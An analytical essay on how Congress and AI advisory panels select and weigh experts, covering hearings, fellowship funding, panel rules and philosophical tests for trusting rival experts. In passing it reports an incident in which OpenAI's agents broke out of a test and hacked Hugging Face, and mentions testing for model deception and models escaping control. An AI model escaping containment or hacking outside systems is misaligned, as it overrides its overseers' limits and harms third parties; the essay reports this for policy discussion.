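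Two House subcommittee chairs, Eric Burlison and William Timmons, announced six participants for a roundtable on 16 April to hear "how we can use AI to promote American dominance" (Office of Rep. Eric Burlison, *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity*, 2026). Three were from industry: executives of John Deere and the manufacturer Divergent Technologies, and a lobbyist for the National Association of Manufacturers. The others were a university's chief AI officer, the president of a technology think tank, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official now at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

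The House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026) shows that Burlison opened in the same spirit, urging leaders to embrace AI. But *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, says that Eli Crane, a Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the think-tank president, did not think AI would kill anyone, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. The report also quotes Spencer Overton, a law professor missing from the announced list, who told members that voters expected them, not companies, to provide protection. So the chairs could pick most of the panelists but had little control over the questions, and Crane had to put his to a panel with no specialist in how AI systems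 fail.

Senator Bernie Sanders, who had introduced a bill to pause AI development, invited all senators to a private briefing on 16 September. In his letter, quoted in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026), he promised "some of the leading experts in the world" on the dangers AI poses for humanity. He also pointed to a post by Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic because he thought that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, took those dangers seriously.

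Sanders invited three speakers with different credentials. Geoffrey Hinton is one of the most famous scientists in the field. Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. Ajeya Cotra had helped to investigate an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Only Cotra was invited for her knowledge of a particular event, which other investigators could confirm or dispute. Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that the programme had no speaker from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. None of the three speakers was a prominent sceptic of catastrophic risk. Tegmark said afterwards that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington, according to Cirrone (2026) in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie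 Sanders, Steve Bannon*. He had come to raise that concern, so his statement is weak evidence that the briefing changed anyone's mind.

**Liability for AI agents.** Hawley held a public hearing on the same incident two weeks later. He used the subcommittee he chairs, which is responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. The day before, he had announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) lists his five witnesses:

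- Chris Painter, president of METR, which had investigated the hack;
- Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception;
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University;
- Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems from hackers;
- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI.

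Four of the five had an obvious connection to the subject. Painter's organisation had investigated the hack, so he could tell senators that about 700 agents had taken part (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Ohm, whose expertise matched Hawley's bill, recommended strict liability, under which a developer can owe damages without having been careless. Kokotajlo's reputation, by contrast, rests largely on forecasts, so a list of his past forecasts and their outcomes would be a more relevant credential than a job title.

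The expert panel did not settle the argument. Two of Hawley's fellow Republicans, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, kept bringing up competition with China, a subject in which no witness specialized.

Lawmakers with different aims continued to choose different kinds of witnesses that autumn. Shortly before a meeting between President Trump and Xi Jinping, Ro Khanna led a House hearing on AI governance, where Miriam Vogel, head of the nonprofit EqualAI, argued that good governance doesn't slow innovation (Revell (2026), in *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*). On 1 December, Obernolte chaired a hearing on how AI is improving American lives. The House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) lists the heads of a veterans' accessibility group and a space biotechnology company, a co-founder of a drug-design company, and the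 mathematician Terence Tao. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* announces a 10 December hearing on the country's readiness for a major AI incident. Three of its four witnesses come from cybersecurity companies or an industry coalition, including the chief executive of Dragos, whose colleague testified at Hawley's hearing ten weeks earlier.

### Declining to testify

Hawley had also invited Altman, who declined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, and Altman had agreed to testify to the Senate in 2023 and 2025. But a company gives up little by declining, because its executives can still make their case to legislators in private, with no opposing witness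 and no published transcript.

Other executives had similar access. The day before Hawley's hearing, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Musk and Zuckerberg were among those who met Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at the White House. Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Executives have access to Democrats too. In July, Altman and Huang had arranged to see Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (2026).

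A committee can use a subpoena to compel a witness to attend. The Senate Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the heads of X, Snap and Discord before a hearing on child safety in January 2024. The minority party cannot issue a subpoena or call a hearing by itself. In August 2026 a group of House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Speaker Johnson for public hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath, alongside independent experts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, notes that the decision lay with Johnson and the Republican committee chairs, and that Johnson had met Altman in June and called the meeting very good and productive. Casar's group also wrote to the companies, but could not force them to answer without a subpoena. On 2 December House Democrats signalled that they planned to investigate AI companies,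 according to the reporter Johnson (2026) in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*.

### Who pays for the staff?

Congressional staff help choose witnesses and explain their testimony. Some of the staff who work on AI are fellows whose salaries are paid from outside Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973, and TechCongress, a newer programme, places technologists there. Stanford University runs a short course on AI for congressional staff. Offices like these arrangements because they get technical help at little or no cost.

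In October 2023 Politico reported on the funding of another programme, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Its main backer was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker financed largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI, and it had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics argued that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to speculative disasters and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also feared that licensing rules aimed at those disasters would protect the leading companies from competitors.

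Horizon replied that it takes no positions on policy, that donors don't choose the fellows, and that the host offices decide whom to accept. This answers the crudest charge, that donors plant staff with instructions. It answers the worry about selection less well, because a programme whose founders and funders care about catastrophic risk may attract applicants who share that concern, even if nobody asks them about it.

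Two months later Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows whom the AAAS had placed in Congress. These companies have a more direct interest in AI law than a foundation does, so anyone who objects to Horizon's funding on principle should object to this too. The two sets of donors also have partly opposed aims, and their fellows may push the same committee toward different policies.

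The reporting established who paid the fellows, but not whether the money changed a bill or a witness list, which is much harder to find out. Researchers would have to compare the witnesses and amendments of offices with fellows against those of similar offices without them, and account for offices already worried about AI being more likely to ask for a fellow. An office that turns fellows away may have nobody who can follow a witness's technical claims, and would then have to rely even more on the witnesses, many of whom also work for someone with a stake in the law.

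## How are the members of AI advisory panels chosen?

Governments also get advice on AI from advisory panels. A witness at a hearing speaks for five minutes, but panel members may serve for years and usually write their advice together. The people who appoint panel members mostly look for scientific standing, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of nationalities, genders or interests. Three international bodies that advise on AI have published how they choose their members, and none lists accurate past predictions as a criterion.

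### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

In the United States, most outside panels that advise the executive branch must follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Congress passed it because advisory committees had multiplied and many worked out of public view. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, count 1,021 committees under the act in fiscal year 2023, more than half of them required by statute.

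The act generally applies when the president or a federal agency sets up or controls a panel and at least one member is not a federal employee. Such a panel can only advise. It must file a charter that states its purpose and renew the charter every two years. The agency must announce meetings at least 15 days ahead and normally let the public in. To close a meeting, the agency head must give the reasons in writing.

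A panel's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work the panel has to do. An agency that creates a panel on its own initiative must file a plan explaining where it will look for candidates and which points of view it wants. When Congress or the president orders a panel, they set the balance in the founding text. They also define the panel's work, which gives them a lot of control over what counts as balanced. If a council's job is to help American companies win a technological race, its appointers could argue that it is balanced without any critics of those companies.

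The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not prescribe how to find members. Agency heads have the final say on who serves unless a statute or the president provides otherwise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023). They may ask the public for nominations but don't have to.

The conflict-of-interest rules depend on a member's legal status. A "special government employee" works for the government for at most 130 days a year and is supposed to give their own best judgement. These members must file a financial disclosure and work with the agency to resolve any conflicts of interest. A "representative" speaks for an industry, a union or another group. Agencies expect representatives to be biased and do not review their conflicts of interest. A professor with shares in an AI company could therefore face a stricter review than an executive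 who represents the industry on the same panel. This makes some sense if readers of the panel's advice can see each member's status, because they then know that the executive is speaking for the industry.

The act does not cover panels made up entirely of federal employees, or groups that the executive branch neither manages nor controls. It also exempts groups whose members advise individually, so an official can hear from several AI executives in private as long as they don't advise as a group. Subcommittees that report to a parent committee are exempt too, and members of any panel may meet in private to gather information or draft papers for a later public meeting. Congress can exempt a panel from all or part of the act by statute. The act does not apply to advice given to Congress, so Schumer could close his AI forums to the public without violating it.

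### Who appoints, and by what criteria?

Two of the five bodies in the table below advise the US president. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) covers all of science, and President Trump relaunched it in January 2025 (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). A 2020 law required the Secretary of Commerce to set up the other, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, according to the Department of Commerce's first call for nominations (2021).

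The other three are international. The EU's scientific panel helps enforce the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's rules. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which writes a yearly assessment of research. The *International AI Safety Report* also reviews research, and governments requested it at a summit in Britain in 2023. Its original rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024).

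| Body | Who chooses | Published criteria or aims | Members | Conflict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAST | US president | Diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education and innovation | 13 in March 2026, 12 of them from business; up to 24 allowed | Federal rules, which depend on each member's legal status |
| National AI Advisory Committee | Secretary of Commerce sets it up, with public nominations | Expertise and a broad range of viewpoints | At least nine | Federal rules; no registered lobbyists in an individual capacity |
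| EU scientific panel | European Commission, after an open call | Expertise, independence, impartiality; national quotas; gender balance | 60, mostly academics | No job or contract with an AI provider; public declaration of interests |
| UN scientific panel | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints | Outstanding expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, geographical and gender balance | 40: 19 women and 21 men | Full disclosure of interests, kept up to date |
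| *International AI Safety Report* | Chair picks the writers; governments nominate an advisory panel | Writers from a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise | Over 30 writers, plus nominees of over 30 countries and organisations | Reports should be open about contributors' interests |

Selection criteria that set no quotas give the appointer wide discretion. The order that re-established PCAST calls for "diverse perspectives and expertise", according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026), and the White House had promised members from industry, academia and government. But only one of the first 13 members was a university scientist, the physicist John Martinis, according to Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026). The others included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Larry Ellison of Oracle.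 In Trump's first term, eight of the council's 15 members were university scientists and only two were chief executives. The White House said in March that it would appoint more members, so the mix could still change.

The EU and the UN both limit how many panel members can come from one country. The European Commission had to appoint one to three nationals of each member state, if suitable people applied, and at least four-fifths of the panel had to come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 11 of the 60 experts under other countries, one fewer than the maximum. When two candidates were equally qualified, the Commission preferred the one from the underrepresented gender. The UN could appoint no more than two people of the same nationality or from the same institution. These quotas prevent one country or company from dominating,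 but they can also exclude a fourth Dutch expert even if that person is better than the only Maltese applicant.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the UN panel's 40 places, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications. The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that Ukraine abstained because of a Russian member, and that the US delegate objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. She also objected to the UN having any authority over AI, so a more open process might not have changed her vote. But her complaint about transparency has some basis, because the resolution required the UN to publish its criteria but not its reasons for choosing these 40 people over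 the other applicants.

The five bodies also treat the AI industry very differently. The EU excludes anyone who works for an AI provider or has a contract with one. It publishes each expert's declaration of interests, which covers jobs, consulting and research funding over the past five years, as well as current investments. Former employees can serve, and Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, is a member. The drawback is that the panel has no current employees of the companies that build the newest models. Companies can instead join a separate Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed at the same time (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). The UN requires disclosure but does not bar company employees. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that supports the National AI Advisory Committee, bars registered lobbyists only from serving "in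 an individual capacity", which seems to let them serve as representatives.

Governments nominate members of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report*, but a separate group writes the report. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, has the final say on the content. The panel comments on drafts, and many of its members are officials. In July 2025 the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page named a lawyer from the Department of Commerce as the US member, but the 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), does not list the United States among the nominating countries. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed that edition. The writers decided which comments to accept, so neither governments nor companies could veto a finding.

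The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) comes closest to covering predictions, among the founding texts and calls for these panels. One of its eight areas of expertise includes "forecasting of AI capabilities and risks". Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and "proven scientific impact". They had to send a CV, a statement of motivation and a declaration of interests, so someone could apply as an expert in forecasting without reporting how any of their forecasts had turned out.

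The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* also lists "foresight and scenario-building" among the relevant fields, but neither the call nor the resolution includes past accuracy among its criteria. This is a little odd, since the UN describes the panel as an early-warning system. The rules for the *International AI Safety Report* do not mention accuracy either. They gave forecasts no role in choosing the writers, although the 2026 edition uses forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction.

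### Standing, discipline and balance

Officials have good reasons to choose members by their standing. Even if they cannot follow a machine learning paper, they can see that other researchers cite it and that a good university employs its author. These are judgements by people who know the field, and they are hard to fake. The panels also mostly do work other than forecasting. The EU panel helps to design tests and decide which models count as a systemic risk, and the UN panel summarises existing research. Someone who reads studies carefully could do this work very well and still be poor at predicting what AI will do in 2030.

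Much of the case for mixing disciplines on advisory panels comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Policymaking During Crises*, the political theorists Moore and MacKenzie (2020) point out that British and American leaders relied mainly on medical experts, although lockdowns also affected schools, jobs and children's welfare. People from one field tend to share assumptions that none of them notices. In *Improve how science advice is provided to governments*, Pielke cites a British parliamentary report that found too little economics in the government's advice. AI raises a similar problem, since a computer scientist may know what a model can do without knowing how employers will respond to it.

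Balance is also meant to get the advice accepted, because governments are more likely to trust a report if people from their own country or region helped write it. This matters a lot to the UN, where many member states have no leading AI company and few AI researchers.

However, choosing experts by standing also rewards people for already being prominent. A scientist may be famous for a discovery made decades ago, which is weak evidence of good judgement about the economy or future weapons. Each appointment can make a person more prominent, because it goes on the CV that the next appointer reads. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU panel, and testified to the Senate in 2023. At least ten of the EU panel's 60 members, including him, wrote, advised on or reviewed the 2026 safety report. Two of the report's senior advisers, Geoffrey Hinton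 and Stuart Russell, have also briefed senators or testified to them.

Some overlap is unavoidable in a small field, and six of those ten only reviewed drafts informally. Bengio may also be on three panels because he is good at the job. But if the three panels agree, a legislator should not count that as three independent opinions.

Balancing the views on a panel does not solve this problem, because it ignores how accurate each view has been. If half the members expect rapid progress and half expect a plateau, the panel is balanced even if one half has been wrong for ten years. Appointers could in principle look at records, and Congress has told them to in at least one case. Stuessy and Marchsteiner quote a statute under which the members of an earthquake advisory committee must be chosen "based solely on established records of distinguished service". But a scientist can build such a record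 without ever making a forecast that anyone could check.

Pielke writes that in many countries, governments put together their pandemic panels without explaining which experts they chose and why. He suggests that officials keep an up-to-date list of experts before an emergency, and include people with different political views where the panel's role calls for it. If officials had to explain each choice, they would at least have to say whether they based it on the person's research, employer or nationality.

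### Should panels publish their disagreements?

Moore and MacKenzie say politicians are tempted to dismiss unwelcome advice as political, or to hide behind advice, as they think British ministers did when they said they were "following the science" during the pandemic. Both are easier when the public can't see what the experts disagreed about. For example, a minister's claim that the science requires masks is harder to defend if the panel has published the arguments on both sides. Open disagreement also makes it easier to change course, because the reasons for the alternative are already public. And experts who have to answer objections may become less overconfident.

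They propose three ways to do this:

- Existing panels could publish minority reports, or vote and publish the result. When expert committees of the US National Institutes of Health voted on whether substances cause cancer, the votes showed that different disciplines judged the risks differently.
- A standing body of experts from many fields could debate and vote in public, like a legislature. Its members would decide for themselves when their expertise was relevant, so politicians could not pick only the advisers they liked.
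- Rival experts could question each other in front of an audience, as in a tribunal.

They want panels to publish carefully written minority statements instead of full records of the discussion, because full records might make members afraid to speak honestly.

Open disagreement on a panel could make the public trust experts less. Moore and MacKenzie cite an experiment in which people who saw numerical estimates of uncertainty became more aware of the uncertainty but did not trust the source noticeably less. This is encouraging, but two professors who contradict each other may damage trust more than a range around a number does. Partisans can also misuse dissent. Furnas and colleagues found that the two parties in Congress already cite mostly different research, and a minority report would give each side another official document to quote. But keeping disagreement private doesn't remove it.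 Pielke describes how experts outside government formed "shadow" advisory groups during the pandemic, some of them useful and some centred on fringe views.

The *International AI Safety Report* has adopted a small part of this idea. Under its 2024 rules, the chair tries to reach a consensus with the governments' nominees and decides if they cannot agree. Nominees who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules include no such option for the writers or the senior advisers, who are more likely to be AI researchers. The 2026 edition has a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, but the disclaimer does not identify who disagrees about what.

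This matters most for predictions. Bengio and colleagues write that between now and 2030, AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. This prediction can hardly turn out to be wrong, because it covers almost every possibility. It may be the strongest claim that all the contributors could accept. If each of them had given a probability for each outcome, a legislator would have learned whether most expected a plateau or an acceleration, and in 2030 anyone could check whose forecast was closest.

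The EU panel will have to settle some disagreements by voting, because it can send the Commission's AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model only if a majority of its members agree. In October 2026 it held a special meeting about incidents in which AI models had escaped control, a subject on which experts disagree a lot. Article 12 of its rules lists what the secretariat must publish, including the panel's opinions and the members' CVs, but not votes or minority views. If 29 of the 60 members supported an alert, it would fail, and Article 12 would not require anyone to tell the public how close the vote had been.

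## On what grounds can a non-expert believe one expert over another?

At the House hearing in September 2025, Samuel Hammond expected AI systems to start building their own successors within the decade, and Nicol Turner Lee thought it would take longer. A member without technical training could not settle this by studying the technology and could only judge which expert was more likely to be right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out this problem in *Experts* (2001).

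Goldman's novice either has no opinions in the field or doesn't trust them enough to referee between experts. A scientist judging a colleague is better off, because the scientist can compare the colleague's claims with what they already know. The novice also can't fall back on the ordinary habit of believing people unless there is a reason not to, since the two experts contradict each other. Goldman discusses five kinds of evidence that might help:

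- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by people able to judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' track records.

### Judging the arguments

An outsider can check some of the claims in an expert's argument, but others require a specialist. An aide could confirm that METR had published the doubling times Hammond cited, but would need much more knowledge to judge whether METR's tasks resemble real work or whether the trend will last. If Turner Lee had disputed either of those points, the aide would have had two specialist claims to weigh instead of one.

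Goldman thinks a novice can judge experts partly by how they argue. Suppose one expert answers every objection, and the other leaves several unanswered. The novice can't tell whether the answers are correct, but the first expert probably knows the subject better. Speed and fluency are weaker signs, because a well-coached witness can have both without knowing much.

Congressional hearings produce little of this evidence because members ask the questions and witnesses seldom get to challenge each other. Moore and MacKenzie propose tribunals in which rival experts question each other. These would give legislators more evidence, but they would also favor skilled debaters.

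### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, in which established experts certify that someone knows the field's methods and accepts its basic facts. But he points out that a person can know all the evidence in a field, and what every leading researcher makes of it, and still be wrong about the main questions. He calls such a person an expert only in a weak sense. A degree or a senior post is better evidence of this weak expertise than of being right about the main questions. Hammond and Turner Lee both held senior posts at think tanks, but neither post certifies any skill at predicting when AI will advance.

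Information about interests is often easier to find. Goldman says that if only one of two experts has a reason to mislead, and the novice has no other evidence, the novice should trust the other expert more. An expert can be biased without lying. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise because companies fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well, but it is large enough that a reader should want to know who funded a study.

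The House disclosure form would not have helped much with Hammond and Turner Lee, because it does not have to list a think tank's corporate donors.

Biases that a whole field shares are harder to spot. Goldman's example is a research community that habitually exaggerates its evidence to win funding. An AI company looking for investors and a nonprofit raising money to prevent an AI catastrophe both gain if people believe that AI will soon be very powerful. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, even though they want different laws. A critic with a sceptical audience has the opposite incentive.

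### When does another expert's agreement count?

A member who judged by how many experts took each side at the September hearing would have been misled. John McGuire wrongly attributed a 2026 date for the singularity to Hammond. Two witnesses disagreed with that date, but Hammond had doubted it too.

Even an accurate count can mislead, and Goldman uses probability theory to show when. Call the forecast H and the first expert X. When X endorses H, the novice should multiply the odds on H by this ratio:

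P(X endorses H, if H is true) ÷ P(X endorses H, if H is false)

If a second expert, Y, also endorses H, the novice should multiply the odds again, by:

P(Y endorses H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y endorses H, if X does and H is false)

Y's agreement adds support only if the second ratio is above 1, meaning that Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Suppose a novice thinks a forecast is 50% likely to be true, and the first expert would endorse it 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 2, so the expert's endorsement raises the novice's belief to 67%. The table uses invented numbers to show what different second experts would add.

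| Second expert | Agrees if forecast is true | Agrees if forecast is false | Ratio | Novice's belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats whatever the first expert believes | 100% | 100% | 1 | 67% |
| Usually follows the first, right or wrong | 90% | 90% | 1 | 67% |
| Checks some of the first expert's reasoning | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 75% |
| Equally reliable and fully independent | 80% | 40% | 2 | 80% |

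A hundred experts of the first type would still leave the novice's confidence in the forecast at 67%. A minority can also outweigh a majority. If ten experts endorse the forecast but nine of them only repeat what the tenth says, and two independent experts of the same reliability reject it, the novice should give the forecast about an 18% chance of being right.

Two AI witnesses who both predict rapid progress because they have read METR's results are close to the case in the second row. If METR's tasks turn out to be unrepresentative, both will be wrong for the same reason. A second witness adds more evidence if they measured progress another way, or looked hard for flaws in METR's method and found none. Advisory panels with overlapping members raise the same problem.

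The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could assume experts are independent of one another until they learn otherwise. Goldman rejected this because people in one field often learn from the same few colleagues. His objection seems right for AI, where many researchers have worked at the same few companies.

Coady (2023), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea. But Coady denies that a follower's agreement is always worthless, and argues that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Followers could at least help a novice judge the first expert's reliability, which the table takes as known but a novice usually doesn't know. If careful researchers have chosen to defer to someone, their choice is some evidence that the person is reliable. A legislator would then want to know why they defer, which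 a list of signatures doesn't show.

### Why Goldman favours track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. He argues that a novice who can't judge an expert's current claims may still be able to judge earlier ones, because a claim that is beyond a novice at one time can be obvious at another. He imagines a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to look up and see.

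If someone keeps making predictions that others can't assess at the time, and the predictions keep coming true, a novice can conclude that the person knows something, without understanding how. A novice can judge repairs in the same way. A car owner may not know why the engine stalls, but can tell whether it runs after a mechanic has worked on it.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for an expert's correct answer when there were many possible answers. Goldman mentions a doctor who picks the right medicine out of thousands, and the engineers who found a sequence of steps that would land a spacecraft on the moon. Many AI forecasts answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a system will pass some test by 2030. Someone guessing will get many of those right, so separating skill from luck requires a longer record.

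Outsiders can check Hammond's forecast about eight-hour tasks because it came with dates. Turner Lee gave no date, so her answer could be proved wrong only if the singularity arrived very soon. Experts who make specific forecasts are easier to prove wrong, so a legislator who judges experts only by their visible misses will end up favouring the vague ones.

Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally find out an expert's record, since a juror, for example, can't research the rival witnesses during a trial. Committee staff are better placed because they can look into a witness before the hearing. They also don't need a record for every expert. Once a few experts have proved reliable, a novice has better grounds for trusting the people those experts trained or recommend. That inference is weaker for forecasting, because a good forecaster may train students in computer science without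 passing on any skill at prediction.

### Anderson's criteria

Anderson (2011) is much more optimistic in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*. She argues that anyone with a high school education and web access can judge which scientists to trust and whether those scientists agree. She proposes four things to check.

Anderson ranks people's expertise on eight levels, from laypeople, through scientists with doctorates in other fields, to the leaders of the field in question. Their testimony deserves much more weight once they regularly publish research in the field.

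**Honesty.** Warning signs include conflicts of interest, faked data, cherry-picked statistics, and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.

Trustworthy experts hold themselves responsible to other experts by sharing their data, submitting their work to peer review before taking it to politicians, and responding to objections. In Anderson's example, someone who rejects evolution says that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged animal to modern whales, and the other person just repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist. This test is easy to pass, though, because even a false reply would be enough if it addressed the point.

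**Consensus.** People should look for reviews of the research, surveys of experts, and statements by scientific bodies.

Anderson tests the method on climate change, using little more than Wikipedia. She quickly finds a survey in which 97% of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. She also finds a petition against the consensus with 31,072 signatures, of which only 3,697 came from people claiming degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. The demonstration is convincing, but climate change is a favourable case because the field is well defined and its experts overwhelmingly agree.

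The method works poorly for AI timelines. To rank Hammond and Turner Lee, an aide would first have to decide whether the relevant field is computer science, economics or something else. Peer review is also hard to use as a test, because AI companies publish many results in their own reports. An aide who relied only on journals would often be working from old evidence.

The consensus test is the biggest problem. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement when experts have not reached a consensus. The *International AI Safety Report* is the kind of consensus document she has in mind, but its writers did not agree on how fast AI will progress, only that progress could slow, continue or accelerate. A legislator can suspend judgement about which will happen, but still has to decide whether to vote for a law, vote against it or put it off.

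Past accuracy isn't one of Anderson's criteria, but a non-expert could extend her test of responsibility slightly to cover it, by checking what an expert did after a forecast failed. By her standards, the expert should explain the miss and revise their view, rather than move the date back five years without comment.

### When is an expert's intuition worth trusting?

Experts often can't fully explain their predictions and ask to be trusted because of their experience. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began with opposite attitudes to such claims when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* in 2009. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but his assessments turned out to be almost worthless.

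They agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, and that it develops only under two conditions. The environment must offer reliable cues about what will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Nurses in intensive care meet both conditions, and some can spot an infection in a newborn before a blood test detects it. Stock pickers don't meet the first, because share prices already reflect any public cue.

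Kahneman and Klein also put long-term political forecasting in the second group. They cite Philip Tetlock's study, in which highly educated specialists were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers, and conclude that the task is impossible. The study doesn't prove this, since the specialists might have failed because of poor methods, but it is a good reason not to trust a specialist's hunch.

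An expert's confidence doesn't show whether the two conditions hold. People feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is thin and repetitive. They may also be skilled at one task but overconfident about a related one, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. A financial analyst might judge a company's prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced.

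AI forecasting only partly meets the conditions. Engineers who train models can often see within days or weeks whether a change worked, so their hunches about the next experiment may be very good. Predictions about test scores a few months ahead also get feedback, and progress on some tests has followed a fairly steady trend. But nobody has practice predicting when AI will build its own successors or whether it will cause a catastrophe. Warnings can also change the outcome. If a forecast of AI-assisted bioweapons leads companies to add safeguards and no attack follows, the forecaster can't easily tell whether the warning worked or was wrong. A famous AI researcher therefore probably has fractionated expertise, with good reason to be confident about models but much less reason to be confident about their effects on society.

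These conditions apply to intuition, and some AI forecasts don't depend on it. Hammond's eight-hour forecast was arithmetic that a legislator could redo. Kahneman and Klein give some support to such simple methods, citing a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas or rules beat human experts in 63 of the studies, did about as well in 65 and did worse in eight. However, a rule needs many similar past cases and stable conditions, and AI has few past cases like the ones legislators worry about most.

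### What do officials actually go by?

Officials respond to evidence, at least when the experts agree. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed US state and local policymakers and showed them established expert findings on three policy debates. The policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their party. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reanalysed the study and reproduced its results almost perfectly. The result is encouraging, but the policymakers did not face Goldman's problem of choosing between two experts.

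Politics matters more when officials judge a source. In *More than Mere Access* (2023), Furnas, LaPira and colleagues gave 436 congressional staffers descriptions of someone approaching their office, and varied who the person was, what they wanted and what evidence they brought. The staffers were no more likely to grant a meeting to donors and lobbyists than to constituents. But they were more likely to use the information, and to recommend acting on it, when it came from a think tank that shared their ideology. The effect seemed strongest among staffers with extreme views.

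It can be sensible for legislators to rely on an ideological ally, who has less reason to mislead them about how a policy would affect their shared goals. But sharing their goals doesn't make the ally good at predicting. Ideology may also be a poor guide on AI, since Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley have both invited experts to warn colleagues about its dangers.

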